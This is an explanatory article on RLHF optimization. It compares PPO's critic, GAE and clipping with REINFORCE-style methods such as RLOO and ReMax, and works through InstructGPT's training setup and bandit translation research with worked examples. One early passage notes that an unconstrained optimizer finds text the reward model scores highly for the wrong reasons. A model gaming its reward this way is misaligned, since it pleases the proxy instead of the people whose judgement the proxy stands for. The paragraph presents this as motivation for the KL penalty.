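# Language-model RLHF as a contextual bandit and the return of REINFORCE-style optimizers

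## The training problem and the parts of PPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model using people's judgements of its responses. People compare responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences as a numerical score, and an optimizer adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with it.

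OpenAI used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) as the optimizer. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Those tasks involve long sequences of decisions, whereas in RLHF a language model usually reads a prompt, writes one response and receives one score. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues argue in *Back to Basics* (2024) that the whole response is better treated as a single action. On this view, the problem is a contextual bandit, a decision problem with one step, and much of PPO is unnecessary, especially the extra network it trains to predict future reward. REINFORCE, a far simpler method from 1992, might work as well. Whether it does depends on what difficulty each part of PPO addresses and whether that difficulty arises in fine-tuning a language model.

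### Three stages and one objective

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one ("learning" may come as "learn" and "-ing"). The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its $m$ tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{m}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens already written. In reinforcement learning, such a distribution over actions is called a *policy*, and a response sampled from it for training is called a *rollout*.

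*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models, using what became the standard recipe. OpenAI started with GPT-3, which had only learned to continue text from the internet. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, GPT-3 learned to imitate answers written by hired labelers, on about 13,000 prompts. In the second stage, the labelers ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a *reward model*, which takes in a prompt and a response and returns one number. The third stage was reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts without any human labels. In this stage, the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and PPO updates the policy.

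The reward model learns from pairs. If labelers preferred response $y_w$ to response $y_l$, the loss for that pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

so the gap between two scores represents the log-odds that a labeler prefers the first response. A gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance, a gap of 2 to 88%. Only gaps enter the loss, which leaves the zero point of the scale arbitrary. The InstructGPT team shifted it so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

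The third stage does not simply maximize this score. A reward model is a stand-in for human judgement, accurate on text of the kind that it has seen, and an optimizer with a free hand will find text that scores well for the wrong reasons. According to Ahmadian and colleagues, optimizing the score without any penalty makes the model's writing less coherent. The objective therefore has a second term:

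$$\max_\theta\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model after supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from it, by averaging $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses that the trained policy generates. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized.

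Because the KL term is itself an average over sampled responses, it can go into the reward:

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the KL penalty subtracts $0.1\times\ln 20\approx 0.3$ from the score of a response that is twenty times as likely under the policy as under the reference model.

This objective has an exact solution. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives it from older models of human choice. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The rescaling requires a sum over every response the model could write, which nobody can compute, so practitioners sample some responses and follow a gradient.

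### One decision or several hundred

One of the illustrative prompts in the InstructGPT paper is a request for a short story about a bear that visits the beach, befriends a seal and goes home. Suppose the policy responds with a 300-token story and the reward model scores it 1.3.

A contextual bandit formulation treats this as one event. The prompt is the context, the complete story is the action, and 1.3 is the reward. A bandit problem is named after the slot machine, where a player pulls a lever and sees the payout. In the contextual version, the player also sees some information before each pull. The next prompt comes from the dataset and does not depend on the story.

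The same event can also be modeled as 300 decisions in a token-level Markov decision process (MDP), a problem in which each action leads to a new state where the policy chooses again. The first state is the prompt, and each token the policy chooses is added to it. After the policy chooses "A" and then "bear", the state is the prompt followed by "A bear". The process ends when the policy chooses the end-of-text token. If we ignore the KL penalty, which PPO implementations usually apply to each token, the first 299 actions receive zero reward and the last receives 1.3. A score given once to a finished response is called an *outcome reward*.

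Both descriptions are of the same story, and for an outcome reward they have the same expected gradient. But the MDP is an unusual one, and Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts it with the classic exercise of balancing a pole on a moving cart. In that exercise, each push changes the position and speed of the cart and pole according to physics that the learner does not control, and a reward arrives at every step for which the pole stays up. When a language model writes a token, the new state is just the old text plus that token, so the transition is deterministic. Reinforcement learning also often discounts rewards, multiplying each by a factor $\gamma<1$ for every step that it lies in the future. RLHF implementations usually set $\gamma=1$, so the last token's reward counts in full for the first.

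### REINFORCE and the baseline

Fix one prompt and drop it from the notation. The expected reward is $J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R(y)$, a sum over all responses, and the task is to find its gradient from a few samples. Treat $R$ as a fixed number for each response for the moment. The derivation rests on a fact from elementary calculus, $\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi/\pi$, or $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$:

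$$\nabla J=\sum_y R(y)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

The last expression is an average over the policy's own responses, so sampling can estimate it. REINFORCE draws a response, computes the direction in weight space that makes that response more likely, and steps in that direction in proportion to the reward. It never differentiates the reward, so the reward can come from a neural network, a person, or a program that checks a sum.

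An estimate from a handful of samples can be wrong in two different ways. *Variance* is scatter: one batch of responses gives one gradient, the next batch gives another, and a larger batch brings them closer together. *Bias* is an error in the average itself, so that even infinitely many samples would settle on the wrong direction. REINFORCE has no bias. Its variance can be terrible, and the usual remedy is to subtract a number $b$, the *baseline*, from the reward:

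$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R(y)-b)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

The expected gradient stays the same, because the part that involves $b$ vanishes:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]=b\sum_y\nabla\pi_\theta(y)=b\,\nabla\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)=b\,\nabla 1=0$$

Probabilities always sum to one, so no change in the weights can raise them all together. The baseline $b$ can depend on the prompt but not on the response being scored, because it can only be taken out of the sum if it is the same for every response the policy might have written. $R$ also changes with the weights, since its KL penalty contains $\log\pi_\theta$, but differentiating that term adds only $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)]$, which is zero by the same identity.

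A toy example shows the benefit of a baseline. Suppose a logistic policy with a single weight chooses between two responses, each with probability one half, and the rewards are 11 and 10. Raising the weight favours the first response, so $\nabla\log\pi$ is $+0.5$ for the first and $-0.5$ for the second. Without a baseline, a sample of the first response gives a gradient estimate of $+5.5$ and a sample of the second gives $-5.0$. The average, $+0.25$, is correct, but every single sample is off by more than five, and half of them have the wrong sign. With a baseline of 10.5, the first response gives $0.5\times0.5=0.25$ and the second gives $(-0.5)\times(-0.5)=0.25$, so every sample equals the true gradient. In real problems a baseline does not remove all the error, but one near the average reward does cancel the reward model's arbitrary zero point, so that zero point need not matter.

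Lambert traces the name REINFORCE to Williams's 1992 paper, where it abbreviates the update rule. In that rule, the reward increment is a nonnegative factor (the step size) times an offset reinforcement (the reward minus the baseline) times a "characteristic eligibility" ($\nabla\log\pi$). The method therefore included a baseline from the beginning, but there are several ways to compute one. A running average of all rewards seen in training takes almost no computation, but it ignores differences in difficulty between prompts. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples several responses to the same prompt and uses the mean reward of the others as the baseline for each. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) also compares responses within a group. PPO trains a network to estimate the baseline.

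### The critic and generalized advantage estimation

That network is the *critic*, also called the value function. It takes the prompt and a partial response as input and predicts the reward still to come. It is typically another copy of the language model, modified to output one number at each token. It is trained by regression to minimize the squared difference between its prediction and a target computed from the rollout. In the simplest version, the target is the reward received in the rest of the rollout.

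$V(s_t)$ is the average reward the policy earns from state $s_t$ onward. $Q(s_t,a_t)$ is the average if it first takes action $a_t$. The *advantage*, $A(s_t,a_t)=Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)$, measures how much better the action is than the policy's usual behaviour at that point. Suppose the critic predicts a reward of 0.6 for the half-written bear story, and in the next sentence the bear eats the seal. The prompt asked for a friendship, so a good critic would lower its prediction to perhaps 0.1. The drop shows which sentence made the story worse, before the reward model sees the story. REINFORCE with one score for the whole response would penalize every token alike, including those in a good opening.

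The advantage formula that PPO uses was motivated by the *credit assignment* problem, which is working out which actions earned or lost a reward. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues gave the formula a more general analysis and its present name in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), though other researchers had already proposed it. In their experiments, networks with no prior training in walking set a simulated robot's joint torques every hundredth of a second, for up to 2,000 steps. If such a robot falls at step 900, the bad torque may have come at step 850 or step 600, and the total reward after any one action also depends on random variation in hundreds of others. The gradient therefore gets noisier as the task gets longer.

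Their remedy was to let the critic's predictions stand in for part of the future, which is known as *bootstrapping*. The building block is the one-step surprise,

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

that is, the reward just received plus the new prediction, minus the old prediction. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the surprises from step $t$ onward with shrinking weights:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

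The parameter $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1. At $\lambda=0$, the advantage estimate uses only the first surprise and relies on the critic's prediction for all later rewards. At $\lambda=1$, the intermediate predictions cancel in pairs, leaving the actual (discounted) reward minus $V(s_t)$. The estimate then uses no bootstrapping, and the critic serves only as a baseline that varies from token to token.

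For example, a three-token response earns a reward of 1 at the end, with $\gamma=1$, and the critic predicts 0.4 before the first token, 0.7 before the second and 0.5 before the third.

| Token | Critic's prediction before it | Advantage at λ = 0 | Advantage at λ = 0.5 | Advantage at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | +0.3 | +0.325 | +0.6 |
| Second | 0.7 | −0.2 | +0.05 | +0.3 |
| Third | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

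At $\lambda=0$, training makes the second token less likely, because the critic's prediction fell from 0.7 to 0.5 when it appeared. At $\lambda=1$, training makes it more likely, because the response as a whole did better than 0.7. If the critic is right, the second token did hurt the response and the third made up for it, so the $\lambda=0$ update is correct. But if the critic is wrong, $\lambda=0$ makes a harmless token less likely, and collecting more rollouts will not average out the error.

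Setting $\lambda<1$ reduces variance but introduces bias, and the size of the bias depends on how good the critic is. At $\lambda=1$ even a very poor critic causes no bias, only a noisier gradient. Schulman and colleagues considered bias more dangerous than variance, since it can lead training to a poor solution no matter how much data is collected, but they were willing to accept some of it for robots. The weights $(\gamma\lambda)^l$ fade after roughly $1/(1-\gamma\lambda)$ steps, which is 20 tokens for $\gamma=1$ and $\lambda=0.95$. In a 300-token story, the final score therefore affects the advantage estimates for the opening tokens almost entirely through the critic's predictions.

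In its original setting, PPO also used the critic to estimate reward that had not yet been collected. In the version the original paper describes, the policy runs for a fixed number of steps, often far fewer than an episode contains, and then updates, so the critic has to predict the reward from the rest of the episode. In RLHF, a response is normally complete before it is scored, so there is no later reward to predict.

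### The probability ratio and clipping

The remaining parts of PPO deal with reuse of data. Strictly, REINFORCE allows only one gradient step per batch, because that step changes the policy and the old samples no longer come from it. Discarding them is wasteful if each sample takes simulation time to collect. Schulman and colleagues wanted to make several passes over each batch, but noted in the PPO paper that repeated steps with the plain policy gradient often lead to "destructively large policy updates". For a robot learning from scratch, a bad update also harms the next batch of data, since a robot that falls over immediately collects only examples of falling.

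The first ingredient is the *probability ratio*

$$\rho_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}$ is the policy that sampled the batch. Multiplying the advantage by $\rho_t$ reweights an old sample according to how likely the current policy would be to produce the same action, a standard statistical correction called importance sampling. The ratio alone does not limit how far the policy moves, so PPO *clips* it:

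$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

Suppose a token had probability 0.10 when the policy sampled it, and $\epsilon=0.2$, as the PPO paper suggests. If the token's advantage is positive, raising its probability improves the objective only up to 0.12, and beyond that its gradient is zero. If the advantage is negative, the gradient is zero below 0.08. The minimum in the formula makes the limit one-sided, so if the policy has moved in the wrong direction, for example by making a good token less likely, the full gradient still applies and can correct it.

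PPO's predecessor, Trust Region Policy Optimization, pursued the same goal with a hard limit on the KL divergence between the old and new policies. This required a more complicated optimizer and did not work with networks that use dropout or share weights between the policy and critic. Clipping requires changing only a few lines of an ordinary policy-gradient program.

This limit is separate from the KL penalty in the RLHF objective. Clipping compares the current policy with the policy from a few gradient steps earlier, which is updated with every batch, while the penalty compares it with a reference model that stays frozen throughout training. On the first gradient step after sampling, the current and old policies are identical, so every ratio equals 1 and PPO's gradient is the ordinary policy gradient with GAE advantages. Clipping can only matter from the second step on. Lambert puts common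 practice at one to four steps per batch. With one step per batch and samples fresh from the current policy, the ratio and clipping have no effect.

### Four models in memory

Running PPO on a language model can mean holding four large networks in memory at once: the policy, the frozen reference model for the KL penalty, the reward model, and the critic. If each has 7 billion parameters at two bytes per parameter, the weights alone take up 56 gigabytes. The critic needs more memory than the reference or reward model because it is trained during the run, which requires storing its gradients and the optimizer's running statistics as well as its weights. In the robot experiments of 2017, the critic needed very little memory because it was similar in size to the policy, which had only two hidden layers of 64 units.

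PPO does not always need all four models. When a program can check the answer, as in arithmetic, no reward model is necessary. Lambert reports that many projects training reasoning models also turn off the KL penalty, which removes the need for a reference model. That leaves the policy and the critic, and the critic takes up about half of the models' memory.

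## InstructGPT: a one-step task trained with a many-step algorithm

OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes InstructGPT's training environment as "a bandit environment which presents a random customer prompt" and expects a response. The reward model scores that response and the episode ends. But OpenAI's researchers trained the policy with PPO, which treats every token as a separate action. They also applied the KL penalty at each token and trained a critic to predict the reward from partial responses.

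### How OpenAI set up the PPO stage

The critic began as a copy of the reward model. This was sensible because the reward model already turns a prompt and a complete response into a number, and the critic has to do the same for an incomplete response. Both networks had 6 billion parameters, while the policies ranged from 1.3 billion to 175 billion. The need for a critic also influenced the choice of reward model. A 6-billion-parameter reward model saved computation, but the team also chose it because training a 175-billion-parameter one could be unstable, which made it less suitable as a critic.

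OpenAI computed advantages with GAE and no discount ($\gamma=1$). The team does not list $\lambda$ among its training settings, so it is unclear how much the advantage estimates bootstrapped from the critic. The $\gamma$ in the paper's objective is a different quantity, the weight on a term for ordinary next-token training on internet text. The team added this term, which uses neither the reward nor the critic, because PPO had made the models worse at some public benchmarks, including tests of reading comprehension.

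The team split each batch of 512 responses into eight minibatches and went through them once, so the policy took eight gradient steps per batch. From the second step on, its probability ratios could differ from 1, and the clipping limit was $\epsilon=0.2$. Over the whole run, the policy generated about 256,000 responses to 31,000 prompts, roughly eight per prompt. A critic can supply a baseline for a single response, whereas RLOO needs several responses to the same prompt from the same policy.

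Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's responses to those of GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full-sized GPT-3. OpenAI compared its PPO models with GPT-3 and with models that had only supervised fine-tuning, and the results show that reinforcement learning on a reward model helped. But OpenAI did not compare PPO with a reinforcement-learning method that has no critic, so the results don't show whether the critic helped.

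### Translation as a bandit problem

Machine translation researchers had used the bandit formulation, which treats a whole text as one action, for several years before the InstructGPT paper, which lists work in that field among its influences. They wanted to reduce costs, because someone who reads both languages can rate a translation much faster than a professional can write a correct one. However, a system that learns from ratings receives only the rating of its own translation, not the correct translation or the rating that a different attempt would have received.

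Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, built a learner for this situation that, in each round, reads a sentence, samples a complete translation, receives a loss between 0 and 1, and adjusts its weights. They contrasted this with reinforcement-learning systems that pass through a sequence of states. Their model scored translations by weighted features, and the update multiplied the loss by the difference between the sampled translation's features and the average features. For such a model, this difference is $\nabla\log\pi$, so the method is REINFORCE without a baseline.

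They tested it by adapting a system trained on European Parliament proceedings to news commentary. The feedback was a BLEU score, which automatically measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with a reference translation that the learner had no access to. The system's score rose from 25.79 to 27.05 out of 100. A system trained on news commentary with the references available scored 28.54.

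*Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler, 2017) extended the method to neural networks. It describes the earlier approach as reinforcement learning in a Markov decision process with one state. Kreutzer later co-wrote *Back to Basics*, the 2024 paper that argues for the same formulation in RLHF.

The two translation papers also show that the zero point of a reward is arbitrary. Sokolov and colleagues used a loss that was zero for a perfect translation and positive for all others. A perfect translation caused no update, and every other sample became less likely, including good ones. Kreutzer and colleagues used a score that was never negative, so even a poor sample became slightly more likely. When they added a running average of past scores as a baseline, one version of their system gained 4.08 BLEU points from adaptation instead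 of 2.89 on news commentary, and 5.89 instead of 4.18 on TED talks. These are averages of only two runs, and the feedback was again simulated, but the improvement did not require a second network.

Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, define their task as an extension of the contextual bandit, with one source sentence, one translation and one rating per round. For training, they treat it as a token-level MDP and use a critic, as OpenAI later did with InstructGPT. They point out that the problem is still large with a single step. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about $10^{94}$ possible twenty-word translations, and the system can try only one per round.

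Their first attempt used a critic that estimated $Q$, the expected final rating after each possible next word, and replaced the real rating with those estimates. They could not get reasonable results from it. They had adapted it from a supervised system whose critic could see reference translations and received a reward at every word, neither of which was available in the bandit setting. They also suspected that the critic overestimated $Q$ for words the policy rarely chose, which could drive the policy towards a wrong solution.

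Their second method used the critic more cautiously. The critic predicted the final rating from the words so far, and they subtracted this prediction from the actual rating, which corresponds to $\lambda=1$ in GAE. After one pass through the training sentences, BLEU on unseen sentences rose by 1.82 points for German to English and 0.86 for Chinese to English. They did not compare this critic with a simple average, so the gain shows that a critic without bootstrapping can work, but not that the system needed a critic.

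When Nguyen and colleagues also added random variation to the ratings, matching the disagreement they measured among human raters, the improvement on the training sentences fell by about 30%. RLHF with a fixed reward model avoids this source of noise, because the model gives a particular response the same score every time.

### What both formulations have in common

Write $s_t=(x,y_{<t})$ for the prompt and the tokens before position $t$. The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum, and REINFORCE on the whole response breaks up into one term per token:

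$$(R-b)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{m}(R-b)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$$

The bandit method treats the response as one action but still adjusts the probability of every token, giving each the same weight, $R-b$.

To compare the objectives, suppose that the only reward is the final score $R$, that there is no discount, and that each token leads to a known next state. Sampling token by token then produces response $y$ with probability $\prod_t\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$, and the total reward is $R(x,y)$. The expected reward for a prompt is

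$$\sum_y\Big[\prod_{t=1}^{m}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\Big]R(x,y)=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)$$

The left side is the MDP's objective and the right side is the bandit's. They are the same function of the weights, so they have the same gradient.

A discount would break this equality. With $\gamma=0.99$, the reward model's score of 1.3 for the 300-token bear story would be worth only about 0.06 at the first token, and the policy could gain by writing a shorter story with the same score. The known next state matters because it lets the policy's own choices determine the whole response. If a search engine inserted unpredictable text halfway through, the policy could not choose the complete episode as a single action.

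The two methods can nevertheless estimate this shared gradient differently. The bandit method's baseline depends only on the prompt. The token-level method can use any number $c(s_t)$ that depends on the prompt and the tokens already written, since for a fixed $s_t$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[c(s_t)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\;\big|\;s_t\big]=c(s_t)\sum_a\nabla\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)=0$$

The sum runs over possible next tokens $a$, whose probabilities always add up to one. A baseline must not depend on the action being evaluated, which here is only the token at position $t$. The value $c(s_t)$ depends on earlier tokens in the response but not on that one. A critic therefore adds no bias at $\lambda=1$, even if its predictions are poor.

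Bootstrapping goes further, because it replaces $R$ itself. At $\lambda=0$, the weight on an intermediate token is $V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$. If $V$ is exact, then $V(s_{t+1})$ is the average of $R$ over all the ways the policy might continue, and the expected gradient is unchanged. Suppose instead that the critic's prediction is off by $e(s_{t+1})$. The expected gradient then gains an extra term,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e(s_{t+1})\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\big]$$

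which does not generally vanish, since $s_{t+1}$ includes the token $y_t$. An error that is the same for every possible next token still cancels. An error that favours some tokens over others changes the direction of training. The bandit method cannot make this mistake, because a one-step problem has no later state from which to bootstrap.

### The KL penalty at each token

InstructGPT did not strictly have an end-only reward. Token $t$ also incurred a penalty of $\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)\big)$, where the reference was the supervised model. Adding up the penalties gives the penalty for the whole response:

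$$\sum_{t=1}^{m}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The total reward is therefore the same whether the trainer subtracts the penalty token by token or all at once. Without a discount, the objective is also the same. Ahmadian and colleagues subtract the penalty all at once in their version of REINFORCE.

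The bandit and token-level methods do weight individual tokens differently. Suppose that $\beta=0.02$, the value OpenAI used, and that the tokens in a three-token response are twice, five times and twice as likely under the policy as under the supervised model. The penalties are about 0.014, 0.032 and 0.014, for a total of 0.060. The bandit method assigns the full 0.060 to every token. A token-level method assigns only 0.014 to the third token, because that token could not have affected the first two penalties. The difference of 0.046 depends only on the tokens already written, so it acts as a baseline, and leaving it out removes some noise without changing the expected gradient.

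A token's own KL penalty enters its advantage directly and in full, whereas with $\lambda<1$ the reward model's score reaches an early token mostly through the critic's predictions. The per-token penalty thus gives PPO some immediate feedback, but only about distance from the supervised model, not about which sentence the labelers would have liked.

### A two-token example

Suppose a response has two tokens. The first is A or B, each with probability 0.5. The second determines the reward, which is 1 if the response succeeds and 0 if it fails. The policy picks a successful second token with probability 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B. There is no KL penalty, and the average reward for the prompt is 0.5.

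Now the policy writes A and then fails. A was the right choice, and the second token caused the failure. The methods give the two tokens these advantages:

| Method | First token (A) | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only baseline | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Exact critic, λ = 1 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Exact critic, λ = 0 | +0.4 | −0.9 |
| Critic that wrongly predicts 0.5 after A, λ = 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The prompt-only baseline makes A less likely in this update, although A is the better token. This is noise rather than bias. Nine out of ten responses that start with A succeed, and in those A receives $+0.5$. The average is

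$$0.9\times0.5+0.1\times(-0.5)=+0.4$$

which is the true advantage of A. The variance is $0.9\times0.1=0.09$, a standard deviation of 0.3, and averaging over nine responses that start with A brings the standard deviation down to 0.1. The exact critic with $\lambda=0$ gives $0.9-0.5=+0.4$ every time, with no variance at all. So one response tells it as much about A as a very large sample tells the bandit method.

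At $\lambda=1$, even an exact critic gives the first token the same advantage as the bandit method does. The critic's prediction before that token is the prompt's average reward, 0.5, which the bandit method already subtracts. Only bootstrapping removes the noise from A's advantage.

A critic can improve the advantage estimates for later tokens even without bootstrapping. Suppose the response continues for another 298 tokens that have no effect on success. Their true advantage is zero, but the prompt-only baseline gives each of them an estimate of $+0.5$ if the response succeeded and $-0.5$ if it failed. These errors cancel over many responses, but in any one batch they push hundreds of irrelevant probabilities up or down. An exact critic predicts the outcome correctly after the second token, so all 298 get an advantage of zero at any value of $\lambda$. An accurate critic can therefore help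 more when responses are longer.

In the last row of the table, a critic that wrongly predicts 0.5 after A gives A an advantage of $0.5-0.5=0$ on every response. If the critic is correct about B, B's advantage is $0.1-0.5=-0.4$, so training still moves the policy towards A, but the gradient for the first token is half as large as it should be. If the critic also predicts 0.5 after B, the policy learns nothing about its first token. If the critic is correct about B but predicts less than 0.1 after A, it ranks A below B, and training moves the policy towards the worse choice. Sampling more responses helps only if the critic learns from them.

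The bandit view thus describes exactly what RLHF maximizes, but it does not prove that credit assignment is useless. On one response in ten, the prompt-only baseline pushes the first token in the wrong direction, whereas an exact critic with $\lambda=0$ never does. A real critic has to learn its predictions from the same rewards, and its errors may do more harm than the noise it removes. Ahmadian and colleagues concluded in 2024 that partial responses need not be modelled. That conclusion had to rest on the gradient noise and critic accuracy in their experiments, since having a single reward at the end does not settle the question.

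## ReMax and RLOO: two papers that removed the critic

By early 2024, two research groups had trained language models without a critic and reported results at least as good as PPO's. *ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023, published at ICML 2024) replaced the critic's prediction with the score of one extra response. *Back to Basics*, by Ahmadian and colleagues at Cohere, used RLOO and argued more broadly that PPO is the wrong tool for RLHF.

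### ReMax: the greedy response as a baseline

Li and colleagues start from three differences between RLHF and the problems PPO was designed for, with the strategy video game StarCraft II as their example. A language model can write a complete response in seconds ("fast simulation"), whereas testing a strategy in the game takes a long match. Adding a given token to a given text always produces the same text ("deterministic transitions"), whereas the next state of the game is partly random. The reward model gives one score at the end of the response ("trajectory-level rewards"), whereas the game gives rewards along the way.

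Each difference weakens a reason for having a critic. If complete responses are quick to generate, there is little need to predict how an unfinished one will turn out. Deterministic transitions remove a source of noise that a critic would otherwise help average out. If the only score comes at the end, the critic has no intermediate rewards to learn from.

The policy's random choice of tokens still adds noise, and Li and colleagues found that this noise can destabilize training. They ran REINFORCE without a baseline on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) data, a collection of conversations in which people chose the better of two assistant replies. Training tended to diverge with OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta. With the larger Llama-2-7B, training did not diverge, but it was unstable and ended with lower rewards than ReMax.

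The scale of the rewards helps explain why. In a single batch for the Llama model, scores ranged from −14.25 to 7.25. Some of that spread comes from differences between prompts, since a request for a short story about a best friend produces a different range of scores from a question about the capital of New Zealand. Subtracting a running average of all rewards does not remove these differences. Suppose the policy's stories average −4, its geography answers average +4, and the running average is 0. Then the update makes almost every story less likely, including the good ones, and almost every geography answer more likely. These errors cancel over many samples, but they add a lot of noise to any one batch.

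ReMax therefore uses a separate baseline for each prompt. The policy writes one response $y$ by sampling as usual, and another, $\bar y$, by picking the most probable token at every step, which is known as greedy decoding. The reward model scores both, and the gradient estimate is

$$\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\bar y)\big)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

ReMax makes a sampled response more likely if it earns a higher reward than the greedy response, and less likely if it earns a lower one. The gradient estimate is unbiased because the greedy response depends on the prompt and the current weights, but not on the sampled tokens. The baseline also rises during training as the greedy responses improve with the policy.

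ReMax applies the KL penalty token by token, so it is not a pure bandit method. In one version each token receives only its own penalty, and in the other it also receives the penalties of all later tokens. Only the reward model's score applies equally to every token in the response.

The greedy baseline does not always reduce variance. Li and colleagues analysed a bandit with two possible responses and positive rewards, and proved that the baseline helps as long as the better response has a probability of at most one half. Above that, it can make the noise worse. For example, suppose the better response has probability 0.9 and reward 1, and the worse one has reward 0. With a single-weight logistic policy, $\nabla\log\pi$ is 0.1 for the better response and −0.9 for the worse one. The true gradient is 0.09, and every baseline gives that value on average, but the scatter differs greatly:

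| Baseline | Estimate if the better response comes up (90%) | Estimate if the worse one comes up (10%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Greedy response's reward (1) | 0 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Average reward (0.9) | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.24 |
| Best possible (0.1) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |

The rare response has a much larger $\nabla\log\pi$, so the baseline should be close to that response's reward, but the greedy and average rewards are both far from it. Li and colleagues derive the baseline with the least variance, which weights each response's reward by the squared size of its gradient, but computing it would take too much computation to be practical. They suggest that the extra noise may even be useful, because it slows training once the policy already prefers the best response, which guards against overfitting to the reward model. This interpretation seems optimistic.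 The example also shows that an exact critic used only as a baseline would not always reduce noise, because it would predict the average reward at the first token.

### What ReMax saved

ReMax generates a second response instead of training a second model. If generating a batch of responses takes time $t_{\text{gen}}$ and one round of training on it takes $t_{\text{train}}$ per model, the approximate costs are

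$$\text{PPO: } t_{\text{gen}}+2\,t_{\text{train}}\qquad\qquad \text{ReMax: } 2\,t_{\text{gen}}+t_{\text{train}}$$

ReMax is therefore faster when generation takes less time than training. This was the case when Li and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on four 80 GB GPUs. One pass through 33,000 samples took 2.9 hours with PPO and 1.8 hours with ReMax, a 1.6x speed-up.

Part of that speed-up comes from ReMax's lower memory use. PPO fit on the four GPUs only after the team moved the optimizer's running statistics to the computer's main memory, which slows training. ReMax fit without this step. When both methods used main memory, ReMax took 2.0 hours, so the speed-up was about 1.4 or 1.5 times. The 1.6 figure is relevant for someone with those four GPUs, but PPO would lose less time on GPUs with more memory.

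Li and colleagues also found that halving the greedy response's maximum length to 128 tokens cut the training time to 1.4 hours with similar rewards, although a limit of 64 tokens did considerably worse. The score of an unfinished answer is still a valid baseline, but a noisier one if it poorly predicts the score of a complete answer.

The ReMax paper's headline memory saving of 46% is calculated rather than measured. The paper estimates that a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 147 gigabytes during training, including gradients, optimizer statistics and intermediate results, but only about 12.5 when frozen. PPO trains two models and keeps two frozen, for a total of 319 gigabytes, while ReMax trains one and keeps two frozen, for a total of 172. In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the observed memory use was about 37 gigabytes for PPO and 15 for ReMax.

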